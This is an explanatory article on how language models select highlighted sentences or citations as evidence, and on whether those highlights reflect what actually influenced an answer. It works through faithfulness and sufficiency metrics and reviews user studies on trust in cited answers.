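# Sentence-highlighting explanations for language-model outputs: how the evidence is selected and whether it reflects the model's reasoning

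## What does a highlighted sentence claim about an answer?

Sentence highlighting shows evidence for the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The system answers a question about a text and marks one or more sentences in the text as evidence for the answer. The mark may be a coloured background, a numbered citation that links to the sentence, or a quotation. Older papers on text classification call the marked text an extractive rationale, while newer ones mostly use the terms citation or attribution. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generated text with evidence and found that 75% set out to "cite" sources, 62% to "attribute" text to them and 13% to "quote" them. Many papers used more than one of these words.

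A reader can take a highlighted sentence to mean either that it supports the answer or that the model gave the answer because of it. Readers can check only the first claim by reading the sentence.

### How a model gets from text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write this for a response $R$ made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, given a context $C$ and a query $Q$, in a form equivalent to:

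$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If a model gives "June" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of its answer, and "2023" a probability of 0.8 after "June", then "June 2023" has a probability of 0.72. Removing a sentence from the context and running the model again might lower that probability to 0.55, even if "June 2023" is still the most likely answer. Many methods use such changes in probability to choose which sentences to highlight. For a phrase inside a long answer, the calculation includes only the phrase's own tokens and keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed.

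The context is the text the model receives with the question, such as an uploaded contract. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages and adds them to the context. The model also has parametric memory, which is whatever it retains from training and can state without any context. The probabilities in the formula depend on both, and the wording of an answer doesn't show which one a given word came from.

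Here is an invented example. A user asks, "When did the Harwick bridge reopen?" The context has five sentences:

- S1: The bridge closed in March 2021 after an inspection.
- S2: Repairs were planned to take a year.
- S3: The bridge reopened on 4 June 2023.
- S4: A council newsletter confirmed the June 2023 reopening.
- S5: The market is held on Saturdays.

The model answers: "June 2023." Most people would highlight S3, some would add S4, and nobody would pick S5.

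Before a system can mark S3, it has to determine where S3 begins and ends. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use an off-the-shelf sentence splitter. Commercial systems do much the same. According to Anthropic's documentation, its citation feature splits plain text and PDF text into sentences, which are the smallest units its Claude models can cite. A citation can also cover several consecutive sentences.

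Splitting text into sentences can be difficult. *Where's the Point?* (2023) points out that full stops also occur in abbreviations, and that what counts as a sentence is partly a matter of judgement. *Segment Any Text* (2024) says that most tools rely on punctuation, which makes them impractical for text that lacks it. A council meeting transcript could easily lack it. If the splitter fails, a highlight may cover half a fact or three facts.

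### A label with its evidence, a statement with its sources

Much of the older research concerns classification, where the model chooses from a short list of labels and the highlight accompanies the label. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia. Human annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that justified each "supported" or "refuted" verdict. For example, one claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the United States. The "supported" verdict requires two sentences from different pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's population rank. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven such collections, including FEVER, into a shared benchmark for models that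 return evidence with their labels.

Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim. They wanted a strict reading, under which a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. The annotators marked what would justify a verdict, and no model was involved, so their marks can't show what any particular model relied on.

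Generated text has no fixed list of labels. The model writes its own sentences, and each may need different sources, or none. If the Harwick answer continued "It had been shut for more than two years", supporting that sentence would require S1, S3 and a subtraction. *CiteEval* (2025) sorts the sentences of an answer by where they come from: the user's question, the retrieved text, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. But under its instructions, something counts as the model's own knowledge only if it can't be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the other three. A fact that the model recalled from training is therefore labelled "retrieval" if a retrieved passage also contains it. The categories record where a reader could find support, which may not be where the model got the fact.

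### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms researchers now use for the two readings of a highlight. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to produce it.

In their formal definitions, $z$ is a piece of the output and $s$ is a source. A corroborative test $v_{\text{corr}}(z, s)$ returns 1 if $s$ corroborates $z$ and 0 if it doesn't. "Corroborates" can mean that $s$ contains the same words, that $z$ paraphrases something in $s$, or that $z$ follows logically from $s$. A contributive test $v^{M}_{\text{cont}}(z, s)$ returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important $s$ was to the model $M$. Only the contributive test depends on $M$. S3 supports "June 2023" even if the answer came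 from another model or a lucky guess, but whether S3 caused the answer depends on which model produced it.

Worledge and colleagues defined contribution only for training documents, by comparing the model with one trained without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where the comparison takes far less compute because it only requires deleting a sentence and running the same model again.

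Now suppose the model treats the plan in S2 as a record of what happened, adds a year to the date in S1, and answers "March 2022". S1 and S2 caused that answer but don't support it, and S3 contradicts it. A method that selects supporting sentences would mark nothing, while a method that selects causes should mark S2, the sentence a person needs to see to find the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a misread fact of this kind to argue that contributive attribution is useful in its own right.

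Sentences that support an answer without causing it are at least as easy to find. S4 supports "June 2023", but the model may have drawn on S3 alone or needed neither sentence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a programming library for handling data tables. A passage in the context correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of the library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so a deletion-based method scores the passage near zero. Trinh and colleagues count the low score as a failure of the method, and trace the problem to an ambiguity in "contribute", which can refer to the text of a passage or to the knowledge in it. On a strictly causal reading, the low score seems right because the passage made little difference, and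 it misleads only someone who takes it to mean "irrelevant".

 The score is a fair measure of the passage's influence on this answer, and a poor guide to its value as evidence.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) label retrieved documents by whether the model cites them and whether they influence the output. A cited document is "used" if removing it changes the output enough, and a "hallucinated citation" if it doesn't. Uncited documents are labeled "uncited influential" or "low influence" by the same test. The word "hallucinated" can be misleading here, because the cited document exists and may well support the answer. In their worked example, one cited source had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones shifted the output. This shows that citation and influence can differ, but not how often they do. Faizan and Alharthi set the influence threshold separately for each question,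 normally at the median, so about half the documents count as influential regardless of how much they affect the output.

Product descriptions can blur the two readings. When Anthropic announced its citation feature, it promised citations for "any claims derived from the source material". "Derived" implies that the source led the model to make the claim, but a user who opens the citation and finds the fact there has confirmed only that the source supports it.

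### Plausibility and faithfulness

A highlight can also be judged by its plausibility and its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

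They therefore argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, and so does agreement with evidence that people marked in advance. DeYoung and colleagues also say that such agreement doesn't show whether the model relied on the marked text.

Highlights can help users make better decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility,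 or whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, as a third quality to measure separately.

Plausibility is also distinct from support. Whether a sentence supports an answer does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. A sentence that repeats the key words of an answer can look like good evidence without supporting the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

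How much faithfulness a reader needs depends on what the highlight is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and taking advice from it. Someone who only wants the date of the Harwick reopening can manage with a supporting sentence, but a developer trying to find out why the model answered "March 2022" needs to know what caused that answer. The same paper observes that people make assumptions from a highlight about how the model reached its decision. Given the same highlighted sentence, they may suppose that the model summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided and then looked for a justification.

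### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply these ideas to citations of whole documents. They call a citation that links a statement to a document faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document was among those retrieved as context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

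Most evaluations check only the second condition, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. They illustrate how it differs from faithfulness with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and the answer "Berlin". Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. If the model took the answer from Document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. But nearly any model can answer this question from parametric memory, and it may then find a document that agrees and cite that, which they call post-rationalization. Citing Document 1 would still be correct, because the document states the fact, but it would be unfaithful, because the answer did not come from there. A model that post-rationalizes could also cite Document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

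A faithful citation looks the same as one that is correct but post-rationalized. Telling them apart requires an experiment on the model. In one such experiment, Wallat and colleagues found signs of post-rationalization in up to 57% of cases.

By Wallat and colleagues' definition, a faithful citation must both influence the statement and support it. In the misread Harwick answer, "March 2022", the highlighted sentence S2 did influence the answer but doesn't support it. The highlight is therefore faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, at least as far as S2 is concerned, but is not a faithful citation by Wallat and colleagues'. Some authors use "faithfulness" for support alone. The broader usage, in which a faithful highlight shows what influenced the answer whether or not it was good evidence, is more useful for finding errors.

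### Why sentences, and what they hide

In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 12% of the studies use citations to sentences, compared with 43% for whole documents, 40% for paragraphs and 2% for single tokens, though the finer units are growing faster. Some of what researchers know about highlighted sentences therefore comes from experiments on larger blocks of text.

The reasons for highlighting sentences, rather than words or whole documents, are mostly practical. A person can read a sentence in a few seconds and judge whether it supports the answer, which is hard to do with a ten-page document or the single word "June". Testing sentences also takes fewer model runs than testing words. Deleting each unit in turn takes one run per unit, so a context of 100 sentences takes 100 runs, while the same context split into words might take 2,000. Deleting single words also leaves broken text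 such as "The bridge reopened on 4 2023", and the effect of the broken grammar on the model's output is hard to separate from the effect of the missing fact.

A highlighted sentence doesn't show which of its words determined the answer. A highlight on S3 covers the bridge, the reopening, the day, the month and the year. It would be the same whether the model connected "reopened" with the question or just picked the latest date in the text. That shortcut happens to work here, but it would fail if the next sentence gave a later date for a festival.

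Evidence can also be spread out. In Thorne and colleagues' collection, 16.82% of claims need evidence combined from several sentences, and 12.15% need it from more than one page. Even a sentence that seems complete may depend on a name given elsewhere. *LAQuer* (2025), which traces selected phrases of an answer back to their sources, has an example in which the name "Brett Kavanaugh" comes from a separate sentence, so the system needs extra source text to attribute the phrase accurately. The Harwick text has the same problem, since none of its five sentences identifies the bridge.

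Sun notes that scoring tokens separately can't capture interactions between tokens that jointly influence a prediction, and the same holds for sentences. The wrong answer "March 2022" required the date from S1 and the duration from S2. Separate scores could mark both sentences as important without showing that the model had added the duration to the date.

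## How do highlights compare with human judgement, and how do readers use them?

The simplest score for a highlight is its overlap with sentences that a person marked as evidence. Let $H$ be the set of sentences the system highlights and $G$ the set the annotator marked. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's sentences that the annotator also marked, recall $R$ is the share of the annotator's sentences that the system found, and F1 combines the two:

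$$P = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H|}, \qquad R = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a system highlights S1 (the bridge closed in March 2021) and S3 (it reopened on 4 June 2023) for the answer "June 2023", while the annotator marked only S3. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

Some datasets mark phrases instead of whole sentences. Researchers then often compute intersection over union (IoU), the number of words both parties marked divided by the number either marked. S3 has seven words and S1 has nine, so the same highlight has an IoU of 7/16, or 0.44. If S1 had thirty words, the IoU would drop to 0.19 for the same mistake. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) counts whole sentences to avoid this effect of length.

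### When more than one sentence would do

Annotated evidence comes mostly from fact-checking and question-answering datasets. FEVER provides it for claims about Wikipedia, and HotpotQA, released in 2018, for about 113,000 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in the ERASER collection, the evidence for every question spans several sentences. In an example from Glockner and colleagues, one sentence states that electrons are discharged, the next states that we see this as lightning, and both are needed to answer the question. By their count, 28% of the training examples need three sentences or more.

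In other cases, any one of several sentences is enough. One FEVER claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. A sentence on the Wikipedia page states this directly, and the next one describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended, so a reader can check the claim from either. S3 and S4 in the Harwick text are a similar pair. If an annotator marks both and recall is calculated over them as a single set, a system that highlights only S3 gets 1/2, even though S3 is all the reader needs. Glockner and colleagues compare the highlight with each alternative separately and keep the best match, which gives S3 the full score.

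That fix works only if the annotator recorded the alternatives. The ERASER version of FEVER has about one set of evidence per claim on average. If the Harwick annotator stopped after finding S3, a system that highlights S4 scores zero even though S4 is good evidence.

Annotators also disagree with one another. In *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*, Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues (2024) trained crowd workers to link each sentence of a summary to the phrases in hotel and business reviews that supported it. Six workers annotated the same three sets of reviews, and their average IoU was 61.8 out of 100, counting only content words. They disagreed mainly when a summary sentence made a general point, such as that the rooms were clean, and workers picked different examples of it, each a fair choice. Three sets of reviews are a small sample, but on similar material a system with an IoU in the low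 sixties may agree with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

### Support as judged by another model

Nobody can mark evidence in advance for an answer that a model has yet to write. For generated text, researchers therefore check the citations afterwards, usually with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern. It asks a model to answer questions from retrieved passages of about 100 words and to cite passages for each statement. It then computes two scores:

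- Citation recall is the share of statements that follow from their cited passages taken together. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation fails if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement just as well without it. Every citation also fails if the statement has a recall of zero.

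The same rules apply to sentences. If the Harwick answer is "The bridge reopened in June 2023" and cites S3 and S5 (the market is held on Saturdays), recall is 1, because S3 and S5 together support the statement. Precision is 1/2, because S5 adds no support. If the answer cites S3 and S4, both count as precise, so ALCE doesn't need a list of acceptable alternatives.

ALCE gives no credit for partial support. For the statement "It had been shut for more than two years", citing both S1 and S3 gets full marks, but citing S1 alone gets zero on both scores, even though S1 gives the reader half of what they need. ALCE also requires a citation for every statement, including one that only restates the user's question. CiteEval responds to this problem by putting such statements in a separate category from those that draw on retrieved text.

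These scores depend on the accuracy of the model that judges the citations. To confirm that the bridge was shut for more than two years, for example, the judge has to subtract one date from another. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight language models judge whether a source document supported each sentence of its summary, and compared the verdicts with a person's on 492 sentences. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. These rates don't apply directly to ALCE, which uses an older judge built for entailment, but the judge's errors could easily account for a difference of a few points between two systems' citation scores.

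### Averaging bias in human labels

Developers choose between automatic judges by how well they agree with human labels. In many benchmarks, each label covers a whole summary. By the usual definition, a summary is "faithful" only if the source supports every sentence in it, so one unsupported sentence should make the label negative. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

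Zhang and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks that label whole summaries rather than individual sentences. The five judges scored each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The sentence scores were then combined by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum implements the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. If annotators followed the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

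Another possible explanation for the better correlation with the mean is that a single mistake by the judge can reduce the minimum to 0. Suppose a summary has eight sentences, all supported, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence 57% of the time, and the minimum will then be 0 even though nothing in the summary is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived, for each benchmark, how high the judge's error rate could be before this effect would invalidate the comparison. The limits were 17.5% and 32.2% on two benchmarks, and on the other two the comparison held for any error rate below 50%. All five judges stayed within the limits.

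They also looked at summaries labelled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged a sentence. A person then checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean correlated better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
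| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

HaluEval has the statistically clearest gap because the dataset is so large. But its summaries come in pairs, a published reference and a version that ChatGPT wrote to contain errors, so its labels largely reflect how each summary was made and are weak evidence of how annotators think. AggreFact-Other is stronger evidence. The mean correlated better for every judge, by 0.03 to 0.11, and most of the flagged sentences were unsupported. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm the two correlations were close, but some of the labels may still follow the lenient rule. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed that rule.

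Scoring each statement separately, as ALCE does, avoids averaging over a whole answer, but the same problem can occur within a sentence. When Zhang and colleagues took two datasets with human labels for single sentences and split the sentences into smaller claims, the mean claim score again correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did, for every judge on both datasets. In the Harwick case, this problem would probably affect the sentence "The bridge reopened in June 2023 after a year of repairs." The date is right, but the year of repairs was only a plan, and an annotator in a hurry might pass the sentence. A judge that agrees closely with such labels may have learned to pass partly supported sentences too.

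### The same score for a different cause

Suppose two models answer "June 2023" and highlight S3, but only one took the date from S3 and the other post-rationalized. If an annotator also marked S3, both highlights get an F1 of 1, and an entailment model gives each highlight full citation recall and precision. The scores must match because they are calculated from the text, the answer and the highlight, which are the same for both models. Neither evaluation reruns the models without S3, as comprehensiveness requires, or with only S3, as sufficiency requires.

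A highlight can also score poorly because it is faithful. If the model that answered "March 2022" highlights S1 and S2, the sentences that led to its mistake, the highlight's F1 against S3 and its citation recall are both 0.

An experiment by Glockner and colleagues shows that equally faithful highlights can differ in how well they agree with human annotations. They trained a model that predicts an answer from each sentence separately, keeps the answer it is most confident in, and highlights the sentence behind it. The final label therefore depends only on that sentence and the question. They trained one version on the correct labels alone and another on both the labels and the annotators' evidence. On FEVER, the two versions had similar accuracy, at 90.1% and 90.7%, but their sentence F1 scores were 79.7 and 91.9. Both versions highlight the sentence that produced the label, so the twelve-point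 difference reflects how closely their choices match the annotators'.

The gap was wider on MultiRC. The version trained without marked evidence answered 66.8% of questions correctly, about as many as an ordinary model that read the whole text (67.7%), but its F1 was 21.4. F1 was low partly because a single sentence can cover at most half of a two-sentence evidence set, which caps the score at 67. But precision was low as well, with only about a third of the chosen sentences in the annotated evidence, and results varied a great deal between training runs. Always giving the most common answer gets 57.2% on this dataset, so the model may have been using cues that annotators would not call evidence. If so, the low agreement is useful information about the model that would have been hidden by training the highlights to match the annotations.

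### Highlights and the checking of answers

Readers have only the text, the answer and the highlight to go on, and the scores are based on the same information. Several experiments have tested how marked evidence affects readers' decisions, but most used links or whole documents rather than highlighted sentences.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to sentence highlighting. It examines a prompting method called Highlighted Chain-of-Thought (HoT). The model receives eight worked examples. It then repeats the user's question with tags around the facts it treats as important, and writes a step-by-step answer with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, which cover phrases as well as sentences.

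Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 students to check answers to arithmetic problems and to questions about a passage. They chose 60 right and 60 wrong answers, and made a plain version of each by removing the highlighting tags. Each student judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had up to two minutes for each.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
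| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students more likely to accept an answer as correct, especially when it was wrong. The share of right answers they accepted rose from 79% to 84%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 28% to 45%.

The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. Students' scores had standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, so if the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a gain of six points but probably not a loss of seventeen. Both gaps could also be partly due to the scoring. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered their scores on right answers and raised them on wrong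 ones.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. They weight readers' accuracy on right and wrong answers by how often the model is right on each of 17 datasets, and estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points. On their figures, highlights help overall only if the model answers more than about 75% of questions correctly. But the estimate relies on the uncertain gain in accuracy on right answers. It also treats accepting a wrong answer as no worse than rejecting a right one, which would not suit someone checking a drug dose.

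Some of the mistakes suggest how highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football kicker made in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted two and answered "two", and students accepted it. The third appeared a sentence or so later, unhighlighted. In an arithmetic example, the model highlighted the right numbers but left out a subtraction. As far as anyone can tell from the written answers, these highlights accurately showed what the model had used, but they still drew attention away from the errors.

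### Citations and trust

Citations can also make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

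In the experiment, the chatbot answered first, and the citations came from a later web search for pages that matched the answer, so none of the cited pages could have influenced it. Every citation, including the relevant ones, was therefore unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, but trust still increased.

For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with random ones taken from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that trust increased even then, but the evidence for this is thin. In their statistical model, citations add 0.39 points to the rating and random ones take away 0.27, which leaves an answer with random citations about 0.13 points above one with none. They don't test whether that difference is statistically significant. They find no significant difference between answers without citations and answers whose random citations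 a participant had inspected. Their model also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment supports the conclusion that citations raise trust on average and that random ones raise it less, if at all.

A much larger experiment also found that bad citations can work as well as good ones, but it tested only a mild change. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and replacing valid references with broken or invented ones made no difference. In seven of the topics, however, Li and Aral replaced only one reference, which a participant could easily have missed among several good ones. They changed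 nothing in the other two because Google's own references there were already faulty. The result shows that people don't notice a single bad reference, which is worrying, but it is weak evidence about answers whose citations are all worthless.

One version of the same experiment highlighted statements in green where Google had found similar content and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. These highlights lowered trust, even when an answer had both colours. In HoT, where colour marked facts taken from the question, highlighting made people more accepting. The effect apparently depends on what readers think the colour means.

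### When sources help

Sources can also help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. When there was no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations without links raised agreement with both, to 82.8% for wrong answers and 78.2% for right ones.

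The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a page could contradict Theta's wrong answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. The result probably differs from the one for HoT because a link can give readers new information, whereas a highlight only suggests where to look in a text they already have. If the model overlooked a sentence, its highlights will draw the reader's attention away from that sentence too.

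Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, although people who click may simply be more careful. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants inspected the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and inspecting meant only hovering over a number to see the web address.

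People look at evidence far more often when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed a model's verdicts on eight claims. Two evidence documents were on the same page, in boxes that opened with a click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and three people never opened any. A highlight in a document beside the answer is arguably more like this arrangement than like a link to another website.

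The task may also have encouraged people to read the evidence. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and found that they read the evidence and ignored the model. They then asked participants instead whether they would use the model's verdict or do more research. In the final experiment, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Since everyone had access to the evidence, the study can't show how much of that difference was due to the evidence.

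Some participants seem to have read the explanation instead of opening all the documents. Among those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got a written explanation. Participants who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less. The researchers had removed the source names, so participants looked for other signs of quality, and several took it as a reason to believe a document if it contained statistics.

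## How can one test whether a highlighted sentence influenced the answer?

Testing whether S3 influenced the answer "June 2023" requires changing the context and running the model again. Researchers either delete the highlighted sentences and check whether the answer changes, or delete everything else in the context and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

According to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), the text marked by a good highlight should predict the label as well as the full text does, and the unmarked text should predict it clearly less well. DeYoung and colleagues turned these conditions into scores for classification, and the same formulas work for a written answer. Let $p(A \mid C)$ be the probability of answer $A$ given context $C$, with the question held fixed. Let $H$ be the highlighted sentences and $C \setminus H$ the context without them.

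$$\text{comprehensiveness}(H) = p(A \mid C) - p(A \mid C \setminus H)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(H) = p(A \mid C) - p(A \mid H)$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the answer gets worse when the highlighted text is removed. Sufficiency should be low, which means the highlighted text alone works almost as well as the full text. The direction of the sufficiency score is easy to get wrong, and some papers, such as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse it so that higher is better.

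Suppose the model gives "June 2023" these (invented) probabilities:

| Context | Probability of "June 2023" |
|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.90 |
| Without S3 | 0.88 |
| Without S4 | 0.89 |
| Without S3 and S4 | 0.05 |
| S3 alone | 0.89 |

A highlight on S3 has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01. A highlight on both S3 and S4 has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

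### When either of two sentences is enough

S3 therefore scores almost perfectly on sufficiency and very low on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because S3 gives the model everything it needs, but the model can still get the month and year from S4 when S3 is removed. Anyone who deleted one sentence at a time would find that neither seemed to matter, and might conclude that the model had answered from parametric memory. Only removing both sentences shows how much the answer depends on the text.

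Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Normalized AOPC*, using a toy model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, but removing both changes the output by 1. The two scores can't each equal the effect of removing that input alone and also add up to the joint effect, because the first requirement makes both scores 0 and the second makes them sum to 1. In the Harwick case, the separate effects are 0.02 and 0.01 and the joint effect is 0.85, so any method that divides the 0.85 between S3 and S4 relies on a convention for sharing credit.

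By contrast, the wrong answer "March 2022" combined S1 and S2, so deleting either sentence should make it much less likely, but neither sentence alone would produce it. S2 would score well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency.

A sentence that had no influence on the answer can also get a good sufficiency score. If a model names Germany's capital from parametric memory, even a highlight on an irrelevant sentence gets a sufficiency near 0. It is therefore sensible to measure the answer's probability with no context before interpreting the score. A highlight that covers the whole text has a sufficiency of exactly 0, which is why *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third condition, that the marked text should be short. Scores can only be compared fairly between highlights of about the same length.

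Even at equal size, the two scores can disagree about which of two highlights is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. An input has four parts, and the model's probability for its answer is 1.00 when it sees all of them. Two highlights cover two parts each:

| Highlighted parts | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
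|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency favours the first highlight and comprehensiveness the second. Adding another part never lowers the probability in this example, so the disagreement doesn't depend on unusual model behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two scores measure different properties. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" doesn't specify what a highlight means, so one has to decide that before choosing a test. Sufficiency is the right test if a highlight means "the model could have answered from this alone", and comprehensiveness is the right test if it means "the model would not have given this answer without this".

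### What sufficiency measures

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether a good (low) sufficiency score identifies informative evidence. They used six datasets in which people had marked the words that justify a label, for tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. They trained four small models of 110 to 160 million parameters, including BERT, a widely used text classifier from 2018. If a low score indicates strong evidence, the models should classify low-scoring texts correctly more often than high-scoring ones.

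They did not, and the tendency was often the reverse. Kamp and colleagues compared the highest-scoring tenth of texts with the lowest-scoring tenth. On the dataset where extra training on the marked words had helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts. The gap was 75 points for a second model, 9 for a third and 1 for the fourth.

Part of this pattern probably results from how the score is calculated. The score here is the probability of the correct label given the full text, minus its probability given only the marked words. It can reach 0.6 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, which means the model answered correctly when there are two possible labels. High scores and correct answers would therefore go together even if the marked words had nothing to do with the answer.

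Their reinterpretation of the score is still useful. They rename it "contextual impact" because it measures what the unmarked text adds to the marked text. A high value means that the unmarked text contributed something. A value near zero means that it made no difference on balance, which could be because the marked text is strong evidence by itself, because the unmarked text merely repeats it, or because the model was just as unsure with the full text as with the marked text alone. A negative value means that the unmarked text lowered the model's confidence in its answer. In one film review, the model was more confident of a positive verdict when it saw only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it read the whole sentence.

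Kamp and colleagues also found that, for hate speech, keeping every word that any annotator had marked gave better sufficiency than keeping only the words that all had marked. They take this as a sign that disputed words carry information. The difference could equally be an effect of length, since keeping the words that any annotator had marked leaves out less of the text.

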